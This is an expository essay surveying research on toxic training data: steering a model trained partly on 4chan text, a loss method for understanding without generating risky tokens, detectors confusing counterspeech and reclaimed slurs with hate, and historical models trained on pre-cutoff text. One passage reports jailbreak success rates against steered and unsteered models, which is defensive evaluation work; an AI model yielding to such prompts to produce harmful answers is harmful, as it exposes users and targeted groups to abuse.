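The experiment doesn't show that a model must be trained on abuse to detect it. The labelled examples used to train all the models included abusive text, and even the most heavily filtered model then did fairly well. The results for output also have a weakness, because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to select the text to remove and to score what the models wrote. They acknowledge that it labels some neutral text as toxic and reflects the values of the people who rated its training examples.

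### Adding abuse to make it easier to remove

These results seem to force developers to choose between a model that detects abuse well and one that rarely writes it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this trade-off changes if developers plan the base model and its post-training together.

The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on text from C4, which they treated as clean, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five points. Every model got the same amount of C4 text, so none could do worse merely from having less clean text. As the 4chan share rose, the whole corpus grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers trained each version twice.

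Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose, while general knowledge hardly changed. Among models trained on equal amounts of text, accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% at a 20% share and 31.4% at 25%. But the base models also wrote more abuse, as Longpre and colleagues would have predicted.

Li and colleagues then tried to suppress the abuse by steering. They looked in each model for directions that separate toxic text from harmless text, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had looked for a gender direction in word vectors. As each model generated text, they shifted its internal values away from the toxic side in 30 parts of the network. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column shows cross-entropy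 loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's general ability.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
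| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was the more toxic of the two. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both sets of prompts, with almost no increase in loss. Strong steering reduced toxicity the most, but it raised loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the model typically gave the correct next token only about 54% of the probability it had given before.

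The fairest comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model, because their losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). In this comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Its advantage is clear with light steering, but depends on the test when steering is heavier.

### Entangled features

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores what it has learned. It may represent a feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in its internal space. A network usually has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some features overlap. If v_i is the direction of feature i, as a vector of length one, the entanglement of that feature is its largest overlap with any other:

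E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other features j

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical language. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from medical language. If the overlap were 0.2, the side effect would be a quarter as large, and developers could steer harder before the model became worse at other things.

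To test whether rare features are more entangled, Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with four internal dimensions on 12 artificial sequences, treating each sequence as a feature. Sequences that were rare in the training data were highly entangled, but as the researchers added more examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8. By analogy, a filtered corpus contains so little abuse that the model's representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated features, and adding text from 4chan helps to separate it.

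The evidence for this in the larger models is indirect. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the values inside each part of the network. For models trained with 25% 4chan text, the classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate than for models trained with none, and more of them were highly accurate. This suggests that the models trained with 4chan text represent toxicity better, but classifier accuracy doesn't measure how much that representation overlaps with other features.

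The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. The 4chan model's list included "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews". The clean model's list included "Gay" and "rapper". Neither direction represents only abuse, and a detector built on either might react to a group's name.

Beyond some point, more toxic text made the models harder to correct. With steering, toxicity fell until the 4chan share reached 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With preference training, a form of post-training, toxicity on ToxiGen followed a similar curve, from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. Training on example answers made little difference at any share. The tiny transformer doesn't explain the rise in toxicity, since entanglement there only fell. Perhaps the base model becomes so inclined to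 write abuse that the same correction is no longer enough, but nobody has tested this.

Li and colleagues describe 10% as a sweet spot for models and corpora of this size, and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment. They also say they give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text, which seems too strong for a study of one forum's text and one small model design. The benefit also depends on someone applying the steering. Anyone who downloads the base model and leaves it out gets a model more abusive than the clean one.

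### Reading abuse without learning to write it

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) try to avoid that problem by changing the training, using a method they call Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG).

In ordinary training, the model learns from each token in two ways. It tries to predict the token, and then it uses the token as context for predicting later ones. SLUNG changes only the first of these, and only for risky tokens. A classifier gives each token x_i a label l_i, which is 1 if the token is risky and 0 if it isn't. If p_i is the probability that the model gives to x_i after reading everything before it, the loss is

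L = −Σ [(1 − l_i) ln p_i + l_i f_i]

For safe tokens this is the usual loss. For risky ones, the developers choose f_i. The masked version sets f_i to zero, so predicting a risky token does not lower the loss. The unlikelihood version sets it to ln(1 − p_i), which raises the loss when the model gives a risky token a high probability.

Take the sentence "He called her an idiot and she cried", and suppose that "idiot" is the only risky word. The model gives it a probability of 0.2 and later gives "cried" a probability of 0.1. Ordinary training adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss for "idiot" and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, for "cried". The masked version adds nothing for "idiot" and still adds 2.30 for "cried". The unlikelihood version adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22, for "idiot", and this penalty would grow to 2.30 if the model raised the word's probability to 0.9. In all three cases "idiot" remains visible when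 the model predicts "cried", so the model can lower its loss by learning what tends to follow an insult. (In the experiments the classifier scored whole sentences, so SLUNG treated every word in a toxic sentence as risky.)

Wang and colleagues applied this to the last 4 billion training tokens of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. They replaced about 5% of that text with roughly 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. The classifier rated 97 million of these as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. In the masked version, they excluded the prediction loss on both the possibly and definitely toxic tokens. In the unlikelihood version, they penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse.

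The researchers compared these models with three others: the original OLMo, one given only the harmless Reddit sentences, and one trained on all the Reddit text in the ordinary way. They tested recognition by training a simple classifier on each model's internal values to pick out toxic comments. To test output, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective.

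Ordinary training on all the Reddit text resulted in the model that wrote by far the most toxic text. The original model wrote the least but was worst at recognising toxicity. Training on harmless Reddit text didn't improve recognition, so familiarity with the site doesn't explain the other models' better recognition. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than even the ordinarily trained model, while producing much less of it. They kept their advantage after post-training on 150,000 example answers.

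As a side effect, the unlikelihood version became worse than the masked version at predicting harmless Reddit posts. Its perplexity on these posts, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, was 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked version. Penalising abusive Reddit text apparently made the model avoid some of Reddit's ordinary style as well.

A second experiment shows how far SLUNG can separate what a model learns from what it generates. Wang and colleagues trained models on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as risky.

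| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None on these authors | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The SLUNG models learned many of the facts, though fewer than with ordinary training, and usually wrote "he" or "she" in place of the name, even when the question contained it. This is useful in a chatbot but could be a serious fault in a translator or transcriber, because the model couldn't quote a word it had been trained not to write.

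### Substitutes for real abuse, and the limits of small models

Developers who don't want to collect real abuse might ask a model to write some. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) tested this on systems that rewrite toxic text politely. The systems trained on machine-written abuse all did worse than one trained on examples that people had labelled. The human data contained 390 different insults, while the language models kept repeating the same few. A detector trained on such a narrow vocabulary would probably miss much of the abuse people write, though the paper tested rewriting rather than detection.

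*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) instead uses a language model to clean up real text. The model rewrote 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages to remove the abuse but keep any useful facts. Perspective rated the rewritten messages as less toxic than conversations the same model had generated from scratch. This may suit a developer who wants the forum's facts, but it removes the abusive language that a detector has to learn.

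It is uncertain how these findings apply to commercial models, which are far larger. Li and colleagues varied the share of toxic text, but the amount may matter more. One percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens, about four times the size of the largest corpus in their experiment. A large model might therefore learn the concept well from a much smaller share. Wang and colleagues changed only the final stage of training, so it is unknown how SLUNG would affect a model trained with it from the beginning.

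Both studies also measured recognition narrowly. If a classifier can detect toxicity from a model's internal values, the model contains that information, but it may not use it well when someone asks for advice about an abusive message.

Resistance to deliberate misuse is another open question. Li and colleagues attacked their models with 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the one trained with 10% 4chan text. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. Wang and colleagues hope that SLUNG will make such attacks harder, but leave testing this to later work.

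### Using a word and mentioning it

Recognising an abusive phrase is only part of moderation, because people also repeat such phrases to report or reject them. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. A quotation also mentions the words it repeats.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors can distinguish use from mention. Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful or false claim. Someone who explains that the charge of Jewish greed comes from medieval stereotypes has to mention the charge to reject it. Some platforms protect such replies. TikTok's rules, for instance, exempted counterspeech from their ban on harassment unless the reply was itself harassing.

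The researchers used hateful statements, each paired with an expert's reply. A good detector would flag only the statements.

| Detector | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

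Either column is misleading on its own. Perspective's insult score rarely flagged counterspeech, but it also missed most of the hate. HateBERT flagged a smaller share of the hateful statements (22.2%) than of the replies to them (24.4%). GPT-4 did best overall. The sample was small, so GPT-4's 8.9% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and newer models may do better.

The error rate varied with the group being defended. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jews and 9.1% of those defending people of colour, but only 1.2% of those defending women. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that the detectors react to the names of certain groups, which would be consistent with the words Li and colleagues found near their toxicity directions.

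Errors were more common when the text contained quotation marks, which ought to signal a mention. In a similar test on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25.0% of the corrections that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those that didn't, possibly because people are more likely to use quotation marks when the words they are repeating are especially harsh.

Gligorić and colleagues removed most of these mistakes with a better prompt, which explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step. The share of counterspeech wrongly flagged as hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech that GPT-4 caught fell from 80.0% to 77.6%. For every 1,000 counterspeech replies and 1,000 hateful posts, the new prompt would wrongly flag about 73 fewer replies and miss about 24 more hateful posts. That seems worthwhile if the two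 are equally common, but if hateful posts outnumbered counterspeech by three to one, the number of extra hateful posts it missed would roughly equal the number of replies it no longer wrongly flagged.

### Reclaimed slurs

The distinction between use and mention doesn't help with reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. A gay man who greets a friend with an anti-gay slur is using the word, and so is a hostile stranger who says it as abuse. A detector would need information about who is speaking to whom, which the text often doesn't include.

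Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied 300 social media posts. A third contained a racial slur for Black people, a third a slur for gay men and a third a sexist insult for women. For each set, six to nine members of the targeted group judged whether the word was reclaimed and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't.

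The researchers compared these answers with Perspective's scores for attacks on identity. For the racial slur, the average gap between the score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. In effect, Perspective scored all these posts as if an outsider had written them. Every post scored at least 0.40, including one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname.

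A filter meant to protect a group can end up excluding that group's own speech. If it removed everything above 0.3 on this score, it would discard all of those posts, friendly or not. A model trained on the remaining text would have fewer examples of how Black people use the word among themselves, and a detector built on that model might make the same mistake. The objection that Bender and colleagues raise to filters that remove reclaimed slurs therefore applies to recognition as well as to fairness.

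Other research points to the same shortage of examples. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) warns that detectors trained mainly on outsiders' posts overgeneralise from slurs. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a collection of English, Spanish and Italian tweets in which reclaimed uses were far rarer than other uses, and notes that speakers reclaim slurs differently in each language. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that detectors can also mistake features of that slang other than slurs for abuse.

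### The 2026 audit

Perspective is being retired, and platforms are replacing it with language models that follow a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited eight possible replacements on the same 300 posts. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard. The others were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

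The auditors labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory by a majority vote of the annotators, then measured how well each system agreed with that label, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt included definitions.

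WildGuard flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur as harmful. Its developers built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, so the test was outside its purpose, but platforms do reuse such tools. LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the racial and anti-gay slurs at high rates, even though its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which shouldn't cover friendly uses.

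All the systems had most trouble with the racial slur and least with the sexist insult. Chance and Chang conclude that moderation serves Black users worst. The systems' agreement with the annotators is weak evidence for this, because the annotators' agreement with each other followed the same order. Their agreement on whether a word was reclaimed was 0.21 for the sexist insult, 0.10 for the anti-gay slur and −0.03 for the racial slur, where 0 again means chance. No system could reliably match a majority vote among people who agree no more often than chance. Perspective's high scores for every post with the racial slur are better evidence, because they don't depend on those votes.

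The audit also asked people and models slightly different questions. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group. The basic prompt for the models left this out, but the longer prompt included it and defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". The longer prompt improved the results for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat, another general-purpose model. Part of the improvement may have come from the information about the author.

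ShieldGemma received a different instruction, that reclaimed language doesn't violate its policy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed posts a system finds with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that are correct, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. That was the largest gain in the audit, but always answering "reclaimed" would score about 0.74. The instruction lowered ShieldGemma's average estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang point out that the system became more lenient towards both without getting better at telling them apart.

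### When strict rules make sense

That side effect is one argument for a strict rule, under which a platform removes a slur whatever the author meant. If a system can't distinguish friendly uses from hostile ones, an exception for friendly uses will also protect some hostile ones. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues found that even members of the targeted groups often disagreed when they had only the text. An exception for insiders would also require a platform to know its users' race or sexuality, which many people would rather not disclose and abusers could lie about. Exceptions for mentions have a similar weakness, since Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can disguise abuse as quotation or use counterspeech to harass opponents.

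The choice depends on the odds and on the harm of each mistake. If p is the probability that a post is abusive, removing it is better when

p × (harm of leaving abuse up) > (1 − p) × (harm of removing a friendly post)

In the audit's proportions, 1,000 posts would include 590 reclaimed uses and 410 derogatory ones. If a platform knew nothing else about them, removing them all would be better only if leaving up an abusive post did more than 1.4 times as much harm as removing a friendly one. That seems likely for messages to strangers or on a site for children. It seems less likely in a group that gay users have set up for themselves, where p would also be much lower. (The researchers picked many of the posts for their very high or very low toxicity scores, so these proportions don't describe any real platform.)

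The harm from a strict rule falls mostly on the people it is supposed to protect. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues cite reports from Black users who censor themselves so that their posts aren't removed. A platform can reduce this harm if it has more context, such as the rest of the conversation or whether the two people follow each other. Chance and Chang recommend letting automated systems decide only the cases where the meaning doesn't depend on the speaker, sending the rest to human reviewers, and giving the affected communities a say in the policy. Reviewers will disagree too, but they can read the whole exchange before deciding.

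A strict rule against slurs is easier to defend for a model's default output. A chatbot doesn't belong to any of the groups that slurs target, so it can't reclaim one, and little is lost if it never produces one unprompted. A user who needs the word for a transcript or a novel can still ask for it, provided the developers haven't trained the model to be unable to write it.

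## Models trained only on old text

A platform may have good reason to remove a slur, but a historian who studies how people once used the word needs it left in. Goldberg had such scholars in mind in 2021, and researchers have since built several models for them by training only on text from before a chosen cutoff date. These scholars want descriptive accuracy for its own sake, so a model that followed today's norms would be useless to them.

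### Asking a modern model to imitate the past

Asking a modern model to write as if it were 1913 costs less than training one on old text, but the modern model's training data covers later events. If it "predicts" a war, it may be reproducing that data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) call this problem lookahead bias in *A Language Model from 1913*. The modern model's style may also be wrong for the period.

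In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested how well language models imitate period style. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue. A separate program estimated a date for each continuation, and they compared the distribution of these estimates with the distribution for genuine passages. The distance between the two, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.310 when the prompt contained one period passage and 0.350 when it contained twenty. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model they trained from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914, and 0.002 for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, after further training on about 2,000 period passages.

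A program that estimates dates may rely on superficial clues, so the researchers also asked people to assess the models' answers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus, and sunrise on the moon, which a writer in 1913 imagined in rich colours. Models answered questions based on these passages, and three experts judged whether the answers were plausible for 1914. The experts found this hard, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be. Other experts then saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the genuine one.

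| Source of the answer | Judged plausible | Picked as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained further on period text | 80.0% | 30% |
| Genuine text, 1905–1914 | not tested | 56% |

Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require training from scratch on period text. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, go further and call this the only true guarantee that a model stays within its period. However, the experts never saw answers from GPT-1914, and its rambling prose might have given it away. The argument for training from scratch therefore depends on the model's ignorance of later periods far more than on how convincing it sounds.

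### Four models and their cutoffs

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, the 1913 model, on English text going back to 1700. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of the corpus, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and London trial records. They want to use it to study the language, culture and values of the period, and to test whether a model can reason about things it hasn't memorised.

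In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger English model that also learned from newspapers, patents and case law. They chose 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright had expired on works published up to then. They mostly ask questions about AI, such as whether a model can anticipate later inventions, or learn to program from a few examples without having read about digital computers.

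The other two papers describe smaller models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) trained three Polish models, mainly on periodicals, for about $104 of computing. The annotated Polish corpus for the period has only about a million words, far too few to train a useful model. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) trained a Classical Chinese model on 12,262 books to study hindsight and the written language of the past. Its cutoff is the start of the First Opium War, which Chinese historians conventionally treat as the beginning of modern history.

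| Model | Parameters | Training text | Intended cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | End of 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | 349 million | 3.1 billion words | End of 1918 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | Before 1840 |

Kocur measured the effect of the cutoff in bits per byte. Each additional bit halves the probability that the model assigns to a text, and a byte is usually one letter. The largest historical Polish model averaged 0.89 bits per byte on words from the period and 3.95 on later words such as "television". Bielik, a modern Polish model, averaged 1.39 and 1.26. At these averages, the historical model assigns a ten-letter modern word a probability more than a hundred million times lower than Bielik does. When Kocur prompted the historical model about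 the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the date as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

The Polish models also keep old spellings, which matter to historians of language. Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, warns that standardising historical documents can erase cultural and historical nuance. After four passages that used only the older spelling of a common word ending, Kocur's largest model wrote the newer spelling 3% of the time and Bielik 44.5%. (Bielik is a fairly small base model, so a current assistant might do better.)

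### How later text gets in

Libraries often record when a series began instead of when each volume came out. Luo and colleagues found that later volumes had entered their corpus this way. TypewriterLM could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably because of a report on US mineral resources from a series that started in 1882. An earlier version had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from a congressional journal that started in 1789.

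Old books can also contain new writing, such as a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a program to find anachronistic documents and removed them, but talkie can still produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Searching for modern words and dates can flag text that is genuinely old. Kocur could not use "Stalin" as a marker because it was a surname in the press of 1914, and a genuine 1908 report about the repayment of a loan included the date 1968. Kocur removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text, including some duplicates. Kocur estimates that later text still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. Much of it is in translations, including eleven volumes of Proust that a translator finished in the late 1930s.

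The Chinese collections had no publication dates. Liu initially assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The resulting corpus contained twentieth-century text but very little from the two centuries before 1840. The model trained on it began to write the next emperor's reign name when given a list of reign names up to the one current in 1840.

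For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model sort most of the books by title, category, length and opening characters, and then deleted passages with signs of later editing. At least four books in the final corpus still appear to date from after the cutoff, and one medical classic retains 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924. The corpus also contains little text from just before the cutoff, because the court chronicles that dominate its later part end in 1820. Liu tested the model on histories that scholars compiled after 1840, and found that its predictions began to worsen, relative to a modern model's, in passages about the 1820s. The model's effective cutoff is therefore nearer 1820 than 1840.

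Testing a finished model cannot prove that its corpus contained no text from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues asked historical models about 1,744 events and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and a detail that wasn't in the question. The best version of TypewriterLM answered correctly for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of events after it. But a model that gets so few events right from its own period would probably get few right from later ones, even if its corpus included later text. The chat version of talkie scored 34.5% on events before its cutoff and 0.0% on events after it, even though its makers know that its corpus included later text about the United Nations.

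Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but then used Claude, a modern model, to score its answers and hold practice conversations with it. They concede that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically, and after this process an earlier version talked in lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each answer in their training examples to contain only words from a particular document written before the cutoff, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples. Liu released no chat version.

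How much a leak of later text matters depends on the research. One sentence about the outcome of a war could ruin a test of whether a model can predict that outcome, while a few later translations will barely change how often a model uses an ordinary word.

### The Chronologic benchmark

The 2025 study used a few hundred passages from a single decade. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader test of 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, because people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do now. In one, the model has to answer as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922 when asked how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu actually credited Indians. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. Both answers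 come from the period, so a model that only sounds old could still get the question wrong.

The researchers scored models whose probabilities they could inspect by checking whether the genuine answer was more likely than the wrong ones. They also let models write their own answers, which Claude models compared with genuine text. On the hardest questions, they set the scale so that genuine answers would average 90. The table shows some of the results, including those for a model with the same design as talkie but trained on the modern web.

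| Scoring method | Model | Missing text | Writing for a context | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | talkie, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Probabilities | talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Probabilities | Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Written answers | talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Written answers | GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
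| Written answers | GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The comparison between talkie and its twin is the best evidence for training on old text, because only the corpus differs. Some of the twin's low scores reflect style, since it can assign a higher probability to a long answer in modern prose than to a correct one in old prose. The written answers don't isolate the effect of the corpus, because GPT-6 Astra is a far more capable model than talkie in general. Its lead therefore doesn't show that modern text is better for this purpose.

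These results weaken one conclusion of the 2025 study. Prompting failed with GPT-4o, but when GPT-6 Astra writes in the style of a given year, the estimated date of its prose is off by only about four years on average, compared with about 13 for talkie's chat version. As Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) points out, talkie's cutoff is only the latest date in its corpus, so its training doesn't force it to distinguish the 1840s from the 1920s.

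GPT-6 Astra still writes pastiche. It scored 23.7 on a measure of whether prose resembles genuine human writing, and talkie's chat version scored 32.1, while genuine text scores about 100. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate whatever is most foreign to present-day norms, such as by making women too pious or adding "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong. This is a serious problem for anyone studying prejudice, because they might measure a modern model's caricature of the past. A version of GPT-4.1 trained further on period text scored 88.4 for authenticity, but got more of the factual questions wrong than the original.

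Underwood and colleagues think modern models may produce the first convincing historical chatbots, and that models trained on old text suit research that relies on probabilities. They don't yet consider any model they tested accurate enough for that research.

### What the builders do about prejudice

All four models can write things that readers today would find offensive. Kocur defends this most directly. Polish print of the period contained a great deal of antisemitic, nationalist, colonial and misogynist writing. The model reproduces it, and Kocur takes this as evidence that the model has learned what it was supposed to. Kocur argues that suppressing such output would "compromise the artefact's value" for historical research.

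Kocur also tried to measure how often the model brings up such subjects unprompted. The largest model continued 2,577 prompts that named no national, ethnic or religious group, and 320 of the continuations (12.4%) named one, according to a word list. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, about 1.2% of all the continuations are prejudiced, but with so few examples the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Using other models as judges didn't help much, because five of them classified anywhere from 6.3% to 39.9% of the same 301 continuations, flagged by an earlier word list, as prejudiced.

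This screen doesn't show whether the model reproduces the prejudice of its corpus faithfully, amplifies it or tones it down. To find out, Kocur would need to apply the same screen to genuine continuations of the same prompts and compare the rates. The model can also invent evidence. When a prompt raised a hostile debate of the period about a minority, the largest model produced population figures that contradicted each other within three lines. A historian who quoted those figures would misreport the period.

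Luo and colleagues acknowledge that TypewriterLM may produce offensive text, and promise "safety warnings and guardrails" in future public releases. They don't say what the guardrails will be. If they train the model to refuse or soften its answers, they will add the modern values they designed it to exclude. They list "post-1913 social values" among the hardest leaks to detect. A separate filter on the public chat page would leave the model unchanged for historians.

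Kocur recommends much the same arrangement. Researchers can download the Polish models with documentation and terms of use, but Kocur advises against any public chat service unless it has a filter and a visible explanation of what the model is. Kocur therefore disagrees with Luo and colleagues less than their statements suggest. Kocur objects to suppression in the research model, and Luo and colleagues could keep their promise without suppressing anything there.

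Levine and colleagues took a lighter approach with talkie. Their content notice says only that the model reflects the culture and values of its texts and can offend users. They released it under an open licence, along with a public chat page (Willison, 2026). Liu warns that Lüshi-1840 reproduces offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, and intends it only for research. Developers can also control who gets a model. The makers of Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, plan a "responsible access framework" for sensitive material, according to daily.dev.

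A filter on a chat page can't stop someone from downloading an open model and running it without the filter. It does protect people who come across the model by chance, and they are the least likely to know what it is.

### Whose past, and in whose voice

The case for leaving prejudice in a model assumes that the model represents something worth preserving accurately. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who helped build Ranke-4B, subtitled their post *History LLMs* "Giving the Past a Voice". But most people in the past left no published writing. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that published sources mostly record elite experience, and that a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different test.

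Libraries narrow the sample further, adding to the representation bias. About four fifths of Kocur's text comes from the digital collection of one library in Kraków. Liu's corpus leans towards official histories, commentaries on the classics, and Buddhist and Daoist scripture. A model could match either corpus perfectly and still poorly represent how farmers or servants spoke, or what they thought of the groups that educated writers disparaged.

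Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that these models capture the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. He proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, about discourse and about populations. For example, Kocur's models might support the claim that a stereotype was common in digitised Polish periodicals. It would take more evidence to show that the stereotype shaped public debate, and much more to show that most Poles believed it. Researchers who simulate living populations can compare their results with a survey, which is impossible for the Poles of 1900.

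The builders accept much of this. Luo and colleagues write that their model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview", and that its corpus centres on the US and the UK. Levine and colleagues want to add other languages, partly for more diverse perspectives. Kocur published the origin of every document so that users can see whose writing is missing. For Chronologic, Underwood and colleagues sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. These steps help represent writers whom collectors overlooked, but not people who never had the chance to write.

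A chat interface makes these limits easier to forget because the model sounds like one person. The historian Benjamin Breen, in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, describes talking to such a model as talking to a simulated collective rather than a single person. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares talkie to an educated gentleman of the imperial era who is "amazingly well-read, and yet full of bad ideas". The Decoder reports that when asked about a second world war, talkie called one unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The user gets this one confident answer even though many people in 1930 disagreed.

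The same thing can happen with a prejudice. A reader who finds one in an old newspaper can see the date, the publisher and perhaps an angry reply in the next issue. A chatbot leaves these out and addresses the user directly. Learning to chat from etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, as talkie did, may make this worse, because those books give advice. Kocur's visible explanation would help, and a chat page could also show several answers to the same question so users can see where the sources disagree.

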